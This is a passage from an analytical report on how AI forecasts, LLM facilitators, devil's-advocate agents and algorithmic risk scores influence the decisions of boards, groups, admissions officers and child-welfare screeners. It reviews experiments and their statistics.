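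A user may not notice that a model's forecast extrapolates a past trend, because she has often seen the same chart herself. An executive who has already forecast a higher price for Nvidia because the stock has been rising may treat a similar forecast from ChatGPT as confirmation and raise her own again. She would then be counting the same trend twice, since both forecasts rest on it.

General optimism probably explains little of the shift in the Nvidia experiment. On a $140 share, the difference between a 2.0% and a 1.38% monthly return is 87 cents, far less than the $5.11 shift. Extrapolation from Nvidia's steep rise is a more plausible main cause. But the two studies are not fully comparable, because Chen and colleagues hid the companies' names, while ChatGPT had Nvidia's name in the experiment. Its forecast could have reflected years of enthusiastic writing about the company as well as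 the price.

The actual return fell outside GPT-4o's ranges 31% of the time instead of the intended 20%, and ranges that are too narrow make the user too certain. Returns were above the range 19.3% of the time and below it 11.4% of the time. A board that used such a range to decide when to sell its stake in another company would underestimate the chance of a large gain and might sell for too little.

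Executives' own ranges can be much worse. Chen and colleagues cite a survey in which finance chiefs gave 80% ranges for the return on the stock market, and the actual return fell inside those ranges only 36% of the time. The comparison is rough because the survey asked about the whole market rather than single shares. Even so, a finance chief who asked GPT-4o for a range might become less overconfident, while one who asked for a single price might become more so.

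Telling the model to avoid these faults helped only a little. The most effective prompt, which included a summary of research on extrapolation, reduced the effect by about 30%. Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026), a summary of a talk by Green, notes that the models showed these biases despite demonstrable knowledge of them. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro extrapolated much as GPT-4o did. GPT-4o also extrapolated in a similar way when the researchers relabelled the same numbers as changes in cash flow. A finance team that pastes quarterly figures into a chatbot could therefore get a forecast with the same fault, though newer models may behave differently.

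### How well newer systems forecast

Nobody appears to have repeated the Nvidia experiment with a newer model, and related studies differ on how much an AI assistant helps. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, cites an experiment with 991 participants in which an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo made people's forecasts 24–28% more accurate. Kanis and colleagues (2026) found that language models changed how people thought about strategic problems but did not necessarily improve their predictions, particularly when time was short.

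Models working alone have done well on a task closer to a board's. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, a draft paper by Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), tested predictions about 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Language models compared every project with every other and predicted which would raise more. All the projects had launched after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the models, put about 79% of the pairs in the right order, compared with roughly 60% for the best of the human forecasters, who were 346 managers and three investors with MBAs.

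Combining the human and AI forecasts did not beat the best model, perhaps because some of the human rankings were barely related to the results. But the researchers could identify the best model only after the projects had closed, while a company has to choose one in advance. Csaszar stressed that the experiment covered one specific setting, according to the University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*.

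AI systems have also caught up with many strong forecasters on public events. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that hundreds of entrants answered questions such as how much Brent crude would cost and whether a US state or EU country would restrict data-centre development. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning system, spent less than 150 hours on it and a couple of thousand dollars on computing and data.

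The entrants were not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the cup covers only four months. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen calls such tournaments "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests. In stricter contests run by Metaculus, a team of its top human forecasters beat a team of the best bots in all four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, but those results are now more than a year old.

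The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, found that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptionally good forecasting records. But the human forecasts dated from 2024, and the institute had to estimate how they would compare on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these superforecasters worked largely alone, whereas they normally discuss and update their forecasts. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its description of the 2024 data is a fair reason for caution.

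Another problem is that many systems were shown a good forecast before making their own. ForecastBench takes some of its questions from prediction markets, where people trade on whether an event will happen, and it shows entrants the market price, which serves as an estimate of the event's probability. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the public data, found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the price entrants were shown. None did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests, although the top AI system and the superforecasters came close.

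ForecastBench's own test models scored 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. They would have scored 70.9 by copying the price. A company whose treasury staff can already see market expectations for interest rates could easily credit a model with skill that came from the market.

Most board decisions also differ from questions about public events because they depend on what would happen if the company took a particular action. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts expected gradual improvement but thought the systems still trailed top superforecasters. A model that predicts well whether a regulator will open an inquiry may therefore be worse at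 predicting how sales would change if the company bought a rival.

### When to defer to a model

Deferring to a model is reasonable when it has a measured record on the same kind of question and has beaten a stated baseline, the forecast the company would otherwise use. For a manufacturer that buys copper every month, the simplest baseline is that next month's price will equal this month's. If that forecast has been wrong by 5% on average over three years and the model by 4%, the model has reduced the error by a fifth. But if the company's own buyer has been wrong by only 3.5%, the model's record is no reason to replace her forecast.

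The record should consist of forecasts made before the outcome was known. Tests on past events can overstate a language model's accuracy, because the answers may have been in its training data or may turn up in a search. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives this as a reason to doubt several claims that AI had matched superforecasters. The company should check the record again when the supplier changes the model.

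The executives in the Nvidia experiment had no such record for ChatGPT. The discussion group's improvement does not amount to such a record either, because it shows only that the group did better than its own first forecasts. The group might still have done worse than someone who assumed that Nvidia's price would not change.

Few boards buy enough companies to build such a record from their own deals, and they never learn how the deals they rejected would have turned out. A board could instead test a model on deals that other companies have just announced, recording a forecast for each one before the results are known. This would be affordable, because FutureSearch, an AI forecasting company, offers a forecast in ten minutes for a few dollars, according to Hindustan Times. The board would still have to wait years to learn whether the two businesses combined well, but it would learn other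 outcomes sooner, such as whether regulators approved the deal. It might find that it can rely on the model's forecasts of regulatory approval long before it has any evidence about the model's forecasts of savings.

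## AI as facilitator and devil's advocate in group discussion

When all the members of a board see the same AI output, they may agree only because they have read the same thing. Some authors call this algorithmic groupthink, after the older term for a group whose wish to agree stops it from criticising the options. Others describe epistemic capture, in which a group relies so heavily on a system for its facts that it can no longer tell when the system is wrong. One proposed remedy is to use a language model instead as a facilitator, which prompts members to share what they know, or as a devil's advocate, which argues against the option the group favours.

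If a shared output produces false agreement, groups should follow wrong recommendations more often than individuals do, and experiments give some support to this prediction. They give very little support to the prediction that groups will agree on a wrong answer less often when an AI dissents, which should happen if AI dissent is a remedy.

### Groups and individuals with the same advice

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, asked 326 online workers to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Of these, 93 worked alone and 233 worked in 92 groups of two or three, which had to agree on each answer in a text chat. Everyone saw a short profile of each defendant and a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial tool that several US states have used. They all first practised on eight cases with feedback, and COMPAS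 was right on five.

| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched COMPAS, all cases | 60% | 73% |
| Matched when COMPAS was right | 63% | 76% |
| Matched when COMPAS was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Final answer was correct | 55.3% | 57.8% |

Groups followed the tool more often than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, and the difference in accuracy between them was not statistically significant. Groups rejected 32% of the wrong predictions and 24% of the correct ones, while individuals rejected 47% and 37%. Both rejected wrong predictions about 1.3 times as often as correct ones, so working in a group did not make people noticeably better at spotting the tool's errors.

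Accuracy hardly changed because COMPAS was right on only 56.7% of the cases the researchers drew from. If participants had responded in the same way to a tool that was right 75% of the time, groups would have been correct on 0.75 × 0.76 + 0.25 × 0.32 = 65% of cases and individuals on 59%. With a tool that was right 40% of the time, groups would have fallen to 50% and individuals to 53%. Whether the extra deference helps or harms depends on the quality of the tool, as it did with early advice in the INSEAD experiments.

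In the chat logs, some groups opened by agreeing or disagreeing with the prediction, and some members cited it to support their own view. Others used it to settle arguments, and one person wrote, "since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine". Using a forecast as a tiebreaker worked well in the example of the five directors, but that forecast was more accurate than any single director, whereas COMPAS was little better than a coin toss on these cases.

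The set-up also encouraged this use of the tool. Groups had to agree before they could move on, and 43 of the 92 had only two people because members had dropped out, so any disagreement in those groups was a tie. A board of nine can settle most disagreements by a vote, so it might defer to the tool less than these groups did.

Group members also gave COMPAS more credit for correct decisions, and themselves less, than individuals did, but they did not blame it more for wrong ones. Groups whose members had judged earlier cases differently relied on COMPAS less than groups of like-minded people, but they were not significantly more accurate.

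In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues found that groups relied on AI less than individuals did. Forty-six master's students solved 19 logic puzzles with advice from an AI, either alone or in teams of four. The AI was a mock-up that gave 13 right answers and six wrong ones, starting with nine right answers to build trust. Everyone answered privately before seeing the advice. Teams were less likely than individuals to abandon a right answer because the AI gave a wrong one.

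Teams that consulted the AI before talking finished with 79% of answers correct, compared with 75% for teams that talked first and 69% for individuals. The paper reports only six teams, although its error counts imply seven.

The teams that talked first would have made 38 errors in 76 answers if they had combined their private answers, weighted by confidence. They made 32 errors after discussion, and 19 after seeing the AI's advice and having another minute to talk. The advice therefore seems to have helped these teams more than their own discussion did, which does not fit well with the paper's conclusion that talking to peers was the most powerful aid.

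The type of question may explain why the two experiments had different results on reliance. A team can easily expose a wrong suggestion in a logic puzzle, because someone who has solved it can show the others why the answer is right, but nobody can show that a defendant will reoffend or that an acquisition will succeed. The students had also committed to private answers, whereas every group's chat in the other experiment opened with a message containing the COMPAS prediction.

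### Facilitators with no facts of their own

The chatbot that helped teams rank energy drinks supplied important facts. Other researchers have tested facilitators that have no such facts and can influence only how a group talks.

Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, gave 281 groups of five a hidden-profile task in which they had ten minutes to choose a city for a sporting event. On the full information, the fictional city of Eldoron scored 6 (positive facts minus negative ones) and its nearest rival, Myloria, scored 2. But the researchers divided the facts so that Myloria scored 3 on every member's own sheet and Eldoron scored only 1 or 2, which gave all five members reason to start out preferring the wrong city.

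Roughly equal numbers of groups had no help, a single reminder to share information, a human facilitator, or GPT-4o as facilitator. GPT-4o posted a message every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it. It led groups to share more information, mainly by getting the least active members to contribute more. But neither the human nor the AI facilitator significantly affected the final decision, because the few extra facts shared were not enough to change a preference that all members had brought to the discussion.

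*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), a later experiment, had a better result. It asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates by pooling their information. In two thirds of the groups, GPT-5 monitored the text chat. After each new message, it scored how much the discussion would benefit from each of three interventions: a summary, a nudge to a quiet member, or a devil's-advocate message proposing an alternative. If the highest score exceeded 70 out of 100, the system posted that kind of message. In half of these groups everyone saw the same messages, and in the other half each member received private ones. The model had no access to the candidates' ratings.

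Without a facilitator, all three members chose the right candidate in 15 of 46 groups (32.6%). With either kind of facilitator, they did so in 26 of 46 (56.5%). But this measure counts only unanimous groups as successes, and the facilitated groups were much more likely to be unanimous. The numbers in the second column below are calculated from the paper's odds ratios for unanimity, 4.11 and 4.75.

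| Facilitator | Unanimous groups (of 46) | Unanimous and right | Unanimous and wrong | Share of unanimous groups that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 15 | 8 | 65% |
| Private messages to each member | 37 | 26 | 11 | 70% |
| Shared messages | 38 | 26 | 12 | 68% |

Facilitation increased the number of unanimous groups by 14 or 15 and the number of groups that were unanimously right by 11. That is a real benefit, since a random choice would be right only a third of the time. But the proportion of unanimous groups that were right barely changed, and the number that agreed on the wrong candidate rose slightly, though the rise could be chance. The experiment provides no evidence that the devil's-advocate messages prevented false consensus, and it cannot isolate their effect because most participants received them alongside summaries.

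The groups also had a reason to converge, because members earned a bonus only if all three chose the right candidate. Each member's information initially favoured a different candidate, so the groups needed help reaching agreement. Alsobay and colleagues' groups began with evidence for the same wrong answer and needed something to challenge it. This difference may explain the experiments' contrasting results just as well as the newer model or the better-timed messages. A board whose members have all read the same forecast is more like Alsobay and colleagues' groups.

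Private and shared messages led to equally accurate decisions, but participants rated the shared facilitator higher on seven of eight measures. Some of those who received private messages disliked that each member saw something different. The same objection might arise if directors each consult their own AI during a meeting.

### Agreement, satisfaction and influence

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, by Parisi, Thain and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), reports two studies that used a task with no right answer. In groups of three, 879 people discussed how to divide a budget among charities, with $7,200 of real donations at stake. Each group completed three rounds, each with five minutes of discussion. The first study (204 people) compared three language models as facilitators. The second (675 people) compared two styles of facilitation with no facilitator. In one style,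 Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised the discussion. In the other, it stepped in, often with questions, when it detected problems such as agreement without reasons.

Facilitation did not significantly increase consensus. The typical group already scored about 91 out of 100 for agreement after the first round, which left little room for a gain. A gain would also have been hard to interpret, since more agreement is an improvement only if members have good reasons for it.

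Participants still preferred the facilitated discussions, and many said that the facilitator made the discussions more inclusive. Yet the number of turns each person took was about as unequal as before. The facilitators also wrote a lot. In the first study, Gemini averaged 539 words per discussion, while the three people wrote 116 between them.

The facilitators also influenced where the money went. Groups with a questioning facilitator gave 5.5 percentage points less to the Global Fund for Women than groups with no facilitator, and groups with a summarising facilitator gave 3.8 points less. The transcripts suggest that the facilitators often repeated splits that a member had proposed, including unusual ones, which may have anchored the groups to those numbers.

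This analysis was exploratory and made 18 comparisons (nine charities and two styles), so some differences could have arisen by chance. But the reported p-values for these two shifts were below 0.001, which is under the 0.0028 threshold set by a strict correction for 18 tests (0.05 / 18). A chair who uses AI to summarise a debate about next year's investment budget therefore has reason to check which proposals the AI repeats and how often. Asking directors whether they liked the summary would not reveal the problem, because participants in these studies liked the facilitators that shifted their allocations.

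### Passing on a junior member's objections

A member who depends on the others for promotion or pay may keep a good objection to herself. An AI could raise objections without risking either. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested a language-model devil's advocate in groups of two or three. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea in groups where one member had less power than the rest.

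Ninety-six people in South Korea took part in 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". Each group chose a team leader and a contractor, making one decision without AI and the other with it. The instructions steered seniors towards a safe option and the junior towards a bold one, and the seniors would decide whether the junior received a bonus.

In half the groups, GPT-4o posted a gentle counterargument to the majority view after every eight turns, usually as a question. In the other half, the junior could also privately send GPT-4o objections, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors did not know about this channel. The researchers expected the channel to make juniors feel safer, because nobody could tell which objections came from a person.

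| Juniors' average ratings, on a scale of 1 to 7 | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI counterarguments plus relayed objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Juniors were more satisfied when the AI made its own arguments, and felt less safe and more marginalised when it passed on their objections. In interviews, some described watching the group dismiss their arguments. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it". A junior could not easily defend a point the group had ignored without revealing that it was hers. Juniors also had to decide what to tell the AI and then wait for its next turn, by which time the discussion might have moved on.

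The groups chose what the seniors preferred about 80% of the time, and the researchers describe the final decisions as largely unchanged. Only 12 juniors experienced each version of the AI, and they played a role for about 20 minutes per task. Neither task had a correct answer, so we can't tell whether the groups would have done better to follow the junior. The experiment shows that an AI can make a minority member happier with a discussion without giving her more influence over the decision.

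Having an AI present her objection as its own could be worse for a newly appointed director who doubts the chief executive's plan than saying nothing. The other directors would feel free to ignore an objection from the AI, and they might then treat the matter as settled.

### Scoring a human board against a simulated one

*Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* describes an experiment by researchers at INSEAD and the Wharton School in which human groups and a board made up entirely of AI agents deliberated on the same business case. The agents followed standard board procedure and used a structured memory system to keep track of the discussion. Evaluators rated the boards on eight governance criteria, and the AI board did significantly better on decision quality, use of evidence, inclusivity and planning for implementation. The human boards lost focus, returned repeatedly to the same points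 and overlooked data. Experts noted that the AI board was weaker at building trust and showing empathy.

INSEAD's summary calls the scorers "evaluators" but doesn't say who they were or whether they knew which board was the AI. That matters because language models write fluent, well-organised text, which could raise scores for clarity and structure whatever the merits of the decision. If the evaluators knew which board was which, their expectations might also have influenced the scores.

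Even careful, blind scoring would mainly measure the quality of the discussion. Suppose two boards consider the £200 million acquisition described earlier, which needs a 54.5% chance of success to break even but has a true chance of 40%. One board hears from every member, cites all the figures in its papers, approves the deal and assigns each task to a named manager. The other board's discussion wanders for two hours, and it rejects the deal because several directors distrust the seller's accounts. The first board would probably score higher on evidence, inclusivity and planning. But the second made the better decision, because the deal's expected value is 0.4 × 300 + 0.6 × 80 = £168 million, which is less than its price.

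The AI board did better on decision quality, among other measures, but evaluators of a business case can judge only whether a decision looks sensible on the facts provided. Real boards also have to find information that is missing from their papers. For example, a director may know from a former colleague that the target's finance chief is about to resign, which no agent working from the case would know.

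Inclusivity matters in a human group because a quiet member may know something the others do not. But if AI agents have all read the same documents, giving each of them a turn adds no private knowledge, and if they run on the same language model, they may all repeat its mistakes. Their agreement would then be an example of the false consensus that worries critics of AI in boardrooms.

A fairer test would have human and AI boards judge the same newly announced acquisitions, as in the model test described earlier. The article's conclusion is more modest than its title. It recommends AI boards as planning tools for rehearsing discussions, stress-testing options and revealing blind spots, and says they will not replace human boards.

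### Arguing against every deal

The director in Birchall's article uses an AI as this kind of planning tool by asking it to argue against every deal. This requires little effort, and nobody has to take an unpopular position. But unlike a colleague's sincere objection, the AI's objection is not evidence that a particular deal is bad, because the AI objects to every deal.

Suppose the board thinks a deal has a 70% chance of success. From experience, it knows that one director speaks against 40% of the deals that go on to fail and 10% of those that succeed. If she speaks against this one, the chance of success falls to

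(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.07 / 0.19 = 37%

If she raises no objection, the chance rises to 78%. An AI instructed to object will oppose every deal of both kinds, so the chance stays at 70% until somebody examines its arguments. The same is true of a person whom the chair has assigned to object, so the others have good reason to find assigned dissent less persuasive than sincere dissent.

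Assigning someone to play devil's advocate encourages discussion, but *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) cites Nemeth and colleagues (2001), among others, for two drawbacks: the devil's advocate lacks authenticity and can lose acceptance in the group. An AI avoids the second problem because it has no standing among the directors to lose, but its objections are no more authentic than those of a person playing the part.

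An AI devil's advocate is therefore useful for the arguments it produces, and a board can use those without having the AI speak in the meeting. A director could ask it for the five strongest reasons to reject a deal, check them against the contracts and accounts, and raise the ones she finds convincing as her own. If the list includes the risk that a major customer will leave, she can look up when that customer's contract ends. Her colleagues would then hear a sincere objection from someone who can answer their questions. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the roles were reversed: the AI presented a person's objections, and they lost force as a result. No one appears to have tested whether having a director present the AI's objections works better, and it still depends on a director who is willing to speak against the deal.

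## Admissions officers shown one of two equally accurate scores

A board usually sees one forecast of an acquisition's success, although another model with an equally good record might have produced a different figure. Suppose one model gives the £200 million acquisition a 70% chance of success and another gives it 50%. The deal needs a 54.5% chance to break even, so a board that followed whichever forecast it saw would approve the deal if shown the first and reject it if shown the second.

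Disagreement of this kind, called predictive multiplicity, is possible because accuracy measures how many cases a model gets right, not which ones. Two models that each classify 80 of 100 applicants correctly never disagree if they are wrong about the same 20, but they disagree on 40 if their errors don't overlap. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment at a selective US university to test whether such disagreement changes real decisions.

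### One applicant and two possible scores

The university had stopped requiring standardised tests during the pandemic, and applications had risen. Its admissions office wanted a score to help officers decide where to direct their attention. The researchers trained two models on the university's past decisions, using the same method and the same kinds of information, such as grades, courses and activities. Model 1 learned from the 2020–21 admissions cycle, and Model 2 learned from that cycle and the one before. Each model predicted an applicant's chance of admission and converted it to a score from 1 to 10, with 10 for the tenth of applicants with the highest predicted chance.

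In a test on the 2021–22 early-decision round, the models were about equally good at telling admitted applicants from rejected ones. Model 1 would rank a random admitted applicant above a random rejected one 80.9% of the time, and Model 2 82.0%. Yet they gave different scores to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants in the experiment. Disagreements were most common in the middle of the scale, and nearly half were by a single point.

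For each applicant, a random draw determined which model's score the officers saw, and they did not know which model had produced it. Among applicants to whom Model 1 gave an 8 and Model 2 gave a 5, officers saw the 8 for about half and the 5 for the rest. The two groups were otherwise alike on average, so comparing their admission rates isolates the influence of the displayed score. Comparing all high scorers with all low scorers would not, because high scorers usually have stronger files and officers would admit more of them anyway.

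The design also avoided the ethical problem of putting some applicants at a disadvantage by deliberately lowering their scores. Every score came from a model that the university could reasonably have used for everyone.

Lee and colleagues call the quantity they measured algorithmic sensitivity:

algorithmic sensitivity = E[Y(H) − Y(L) | S₁ ≠ S₂]

S₁ and S₂ are the two models' scores for an applicant, H is the higher score and L is the lower. Y(H) equals 1 if the university would admit the applicant when officers see the higher score, and 0 if it would not. Y(L) is defined the same way for the lower score. E is the average over all applicants on whom the models disagree. Nobody can observe both outcomes for one applicant, so the researchers compared the admission rates of the two randomly formed groups.

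A value of 0 means the score shown makes no difference on average, and 0.10 means showing the higher score raises the chance of admission by ten percentage points. Unlike weight on advice, the measure does not require a first estimate. It also does not require a correct answer, so it suits decisions like admissions and acquisitions, where people may never agree on which choice was right.

### A small average effect with a wide margin

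The researchers calculated the effect separately for the applicants each model favoured, because these groups differ. For example, Model 2 gave applicants from families without a college graduate scores about half a point higher on average.

| | Applicants | Admission rate, higher score shown | Admission rate, lower score shown | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 gave the higher score | 7,166 | 4.48% | 4.20% | +0.29 |
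| Model 2 gave the higher score | 7,139 | 4.27% | 3.71% | +0.56 |
| All disagreements | 14,305 | 4.38% | 3.96% | +0.42 |

The overall difference of 0.42 points has a standard error of 0.33 and a p-value of 0.21. If the score had no influence, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in five. Lee and colleagues conclude that decisions were "largely invariant" to the score shown.

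The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to +1.1 percentage points, which is wide relative to the admission rate. The university admitted only about 40 of every 1,000 applicants whose lower score was shown. Showing the higher score could have changed that to anything from 37 to 50, and an increase to 50 would improve an applicant's chances by about a quarter. The experiment rules out the possibility that officers simply followed the score, but not that the score had an influence an applicant would care about.

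If the displayed score influenced officers, larger gaps between the two scores should generally have had larger effects. Lee and colleagues report no consistent pattern, but half of their breakdown by gap size appears to have the wrong signs. For instance, when Model 1's score was three points higher, the admission rate was 5.31% if officers saw the higher score and 1.57% if they saw the lower one. By the study's definition, that is an increase of 3.7 percentage points, but the paper reports it as a decrease. The table below corrects the signs and combines the two directions of disagreement.

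| Gap between the two scores | Applicants | Effect of showing the higher score (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,375 | −0.5 | −1.6 to +0.5 |
| 2 | 3,880 | +1.3 | 0.0 to +2.5 |
| 3 | 2,213 | +2.4 | +1.0 to +3.8 |
| 4 | 1,156 | +0.4 | −1.7 to +2.5 |
| 5 | 462 | −4.3 | −7.2 to −1.4 |
| 6 | 164 | +1.2 | −2.9 to +5.3 |

When the two scores differed by two to six points, showing officers the higher one raised the admission rate by about 1.1 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 1.9), from about 3.1%. This is weak evidence, because it depends on a split made after the results were known. The effect also does not grow steadily with the gap, and it reverses at five points, although that reversal is based on only 12 admissions. Still, the corrected figures undercut the paper's claim that the score made little difference "even when the models disagree substantially". A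 larger experiment would be needed to settle the question.

The paper also checks the effect on applicants whom at least one model scored 9 or 10. It reports an average of −0.5 points, but the same correction changes this to about +0.5, with an interval from −1.4 to +2.4.

### What the score may have changed anyway

Lee and colleagues point out that even an effect of exactly zero would have two possible explanations. Officers may have paid little attention to the score, or they may have relied on it but treated a 6 and a 7 as nearly the same. Admission rates rose with the score, but this does not show that officers used it, because the models were trained on the same office's earlier decisions. Their scores would match new decisions fairly well even if nobody looked at them.

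Every applicant had a score, so the experiment cannot show how having scores affects the review. For example, officers could use scores to choose which files to read early, and this could have changed the whole process without favouring applicants whose displayed score happened to be the higher of the two.

A trial in child protection did include cases without a score. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied teams of about five social workers in Colorado who decided which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In a randomly selected portion of the 4,681 cases, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the risk of a child's removal from home. They consulted it in at least 73% of those decisions.

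Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children for whom the teams could see the score. The teams did not investigate more families overall, or more of the children with high scores. Their written notes suggest that the tool led them to focus their discussions more on information the score left out, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances. Grimon and Mills think it may also have saved the teams the effort of piecing together a family's history. A score can therefore improve a group's decisions without the group following it, and an experiment that varies only the number shown would not measure this benefit.

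### Coarse scores and cut-offs

The admissions score was a whole number from 1 to 10, and the office presented it as a rough guide for directing attention. People may find small differences on such a scale easy to ignore. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, observed this in transcripts of team meetings about 207 reports of possible maltreatment in Douglas County, Colorado. The teams with access to a score looked at it after their initial discussion.

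Those teams paid attention to very high and very low scores but found the middle of the 20-point scale uninformative. One caseworker said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." The two admissions models disagreed most often in the middle of their scale, so officers who also gave little weight to middle scores would have been little affected by which model's score they saw.

However, the Douglas County teams questioned only scores that contradicted their view. They usually explained these away, for example by saying that the score gave too much weight to a family's past. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a score changed the decision, and both scores were high. Some of the teams' objections were reasonable, because the tool did not use the current report, but this habit would lead them to dismiss good scores as well as bad ones.

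The admissions office also had no score that automatically advanced or eliminated an applicant. By contrast, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, set a threshold for its screening tool, which also uses a scale from 1 to 20. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home is 18 or more, the default is to investigate, and a call screener needs a supervisor's approval to depart from it.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that the share of above-threshold cases that screeners sent for investigation rose from 58% before the tool's introduction to 71% afterwards, while the overall share of cases investigated stayed at about 45%. The comparison is not randomised, but the increase came in the month the tool arrived. The comparison also does not separate the effect of the default from that of the score.

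### When the score was wrong

Because of a technical fault, Allegheny County's tool sometimes showed screeners the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the displayed scores with the ones the tool should have produced. Screeners chose to investigate 66% of all cases the tool flagged for investigation, but only 57% of those it flagged by mistake. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest.

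In a comparison similar to the admissions experiment, the share of cases investigated, among those that should have had a flag, was about the same whatever score screeners saw, even when the score was more than 12 points too low. This is weaker evidence than random assignment would provide, because the fault did not affect cases at random.

The screeners could act correctly without noticing the fault, because they had the details of the call and could look up the family's records, which still contained the information the tool had miscounted. A screener who learned from those records that a child had been in foster care could order an investigation whatever the score. The screeners had also learned to judge cases before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start work after the tool is in place would do as well.

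Admissions officers had similar protection. They read essays and recommendation letters, and the models did not use the letters. They were also experienced professionals whose office expected them to use their own judgement. Lee and colleagues did not vary any of these conditions, so they cannot say which mattered, and they warn that people may respond more to scores in other settings, such as those where the score is closely tied to the decision. Their result is therefore not evidence that the human review some laws require will correct a model's errors.

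### The racial gap in Allegheny County

Researchers have also asked whether Allegheny County's screeners corrected a racial disparity in the tool's scores. The best-known figures come from a 2022 study, but its authors reran the analysis when the county supplied better data. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, report the revised results:

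| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The screeners' gap was far smaller than the one the tool would have produced alone, but the county never used the tool alone, and the gap was almost the same as before the county introduced the tool. Before the revision, the tool alone had looked more accurate than the screeners (51.0% to 46.5%), but with the new data it looked slightly less accurate (48.4% to 50.4%). Stapleton and colleagues now draw no conclusion about which is better.

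*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) calls the tool-alone comparison "purely theoretical" and instead compares decisions before and after the tool was introduced. Using more years of data, and counting reports instead of children, it estimates that the tool reduced a gap of 10.9 points by 3.3. The reduction was 6.0 points among the cases with the highest scores, most of which were to be investigated by default. Two of the three authors helped to develop the tool, and other changes in the county could have contributed to the reduction. But the pattern suggests that the default made screeners more consistent in cases where their own judgement had treated families differently. Users can correct their own errors by following a tool, as well as its errors by departing from it.

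### What a board has in common with these reviewers

Like admissions officers, directors are usually experienced and free to reject a forecast. Directors have more freedom than Allegheny County's screeners, who needed approval to override a flag. But admissions officers and screeners handle similar cases constantly, so they get far more practice than directors do.

Boards are also less likely than the screeners to have a full file independent of the forecast. The screeners could make the right decision when the score was wrong because they received the call and the family's records separately from the score. Directors mostly depend on management's papers, which may omit the same information as the model.

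The form of the forecast also gives directors less protection. A predicted saving of £40 million looks more exact than a score of 7 out of 10. Many companies set a minimum rate of return for new investments. If the minimum is 10%, one model's forecast of 11% supports a deal and another's forecast of 9% counts against it, even though the forecasts differ by less than either model's usual error.

A board could ask management to show the results of two models with similar records instead of one. None of these studies tested that, because the admissions officers saw only one score for each applicant. But directors who saw both 70% and 50% for the £200 million acquisition would know that the forecasts differed on whether it was worth the price, and could ask which facts about the target explained the difference.

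## A parole board, judges and hiring managers who could overrule the forecast

The admissions officers could ignore the score they saw, but their decisions had no agreed right answer against which to check whether this freedom helped. A parole board's decisions are easier to check. The board decides whether an inmate may serve the rest of a sentence outside prison, and police records later show whether that person was arrested again. In *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions* (2016), the statistician Berk evaluates the effects of forecasts he helped to develop for Pennsylvania's parole board.

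### Forecasts for Pennsylvania's parole board

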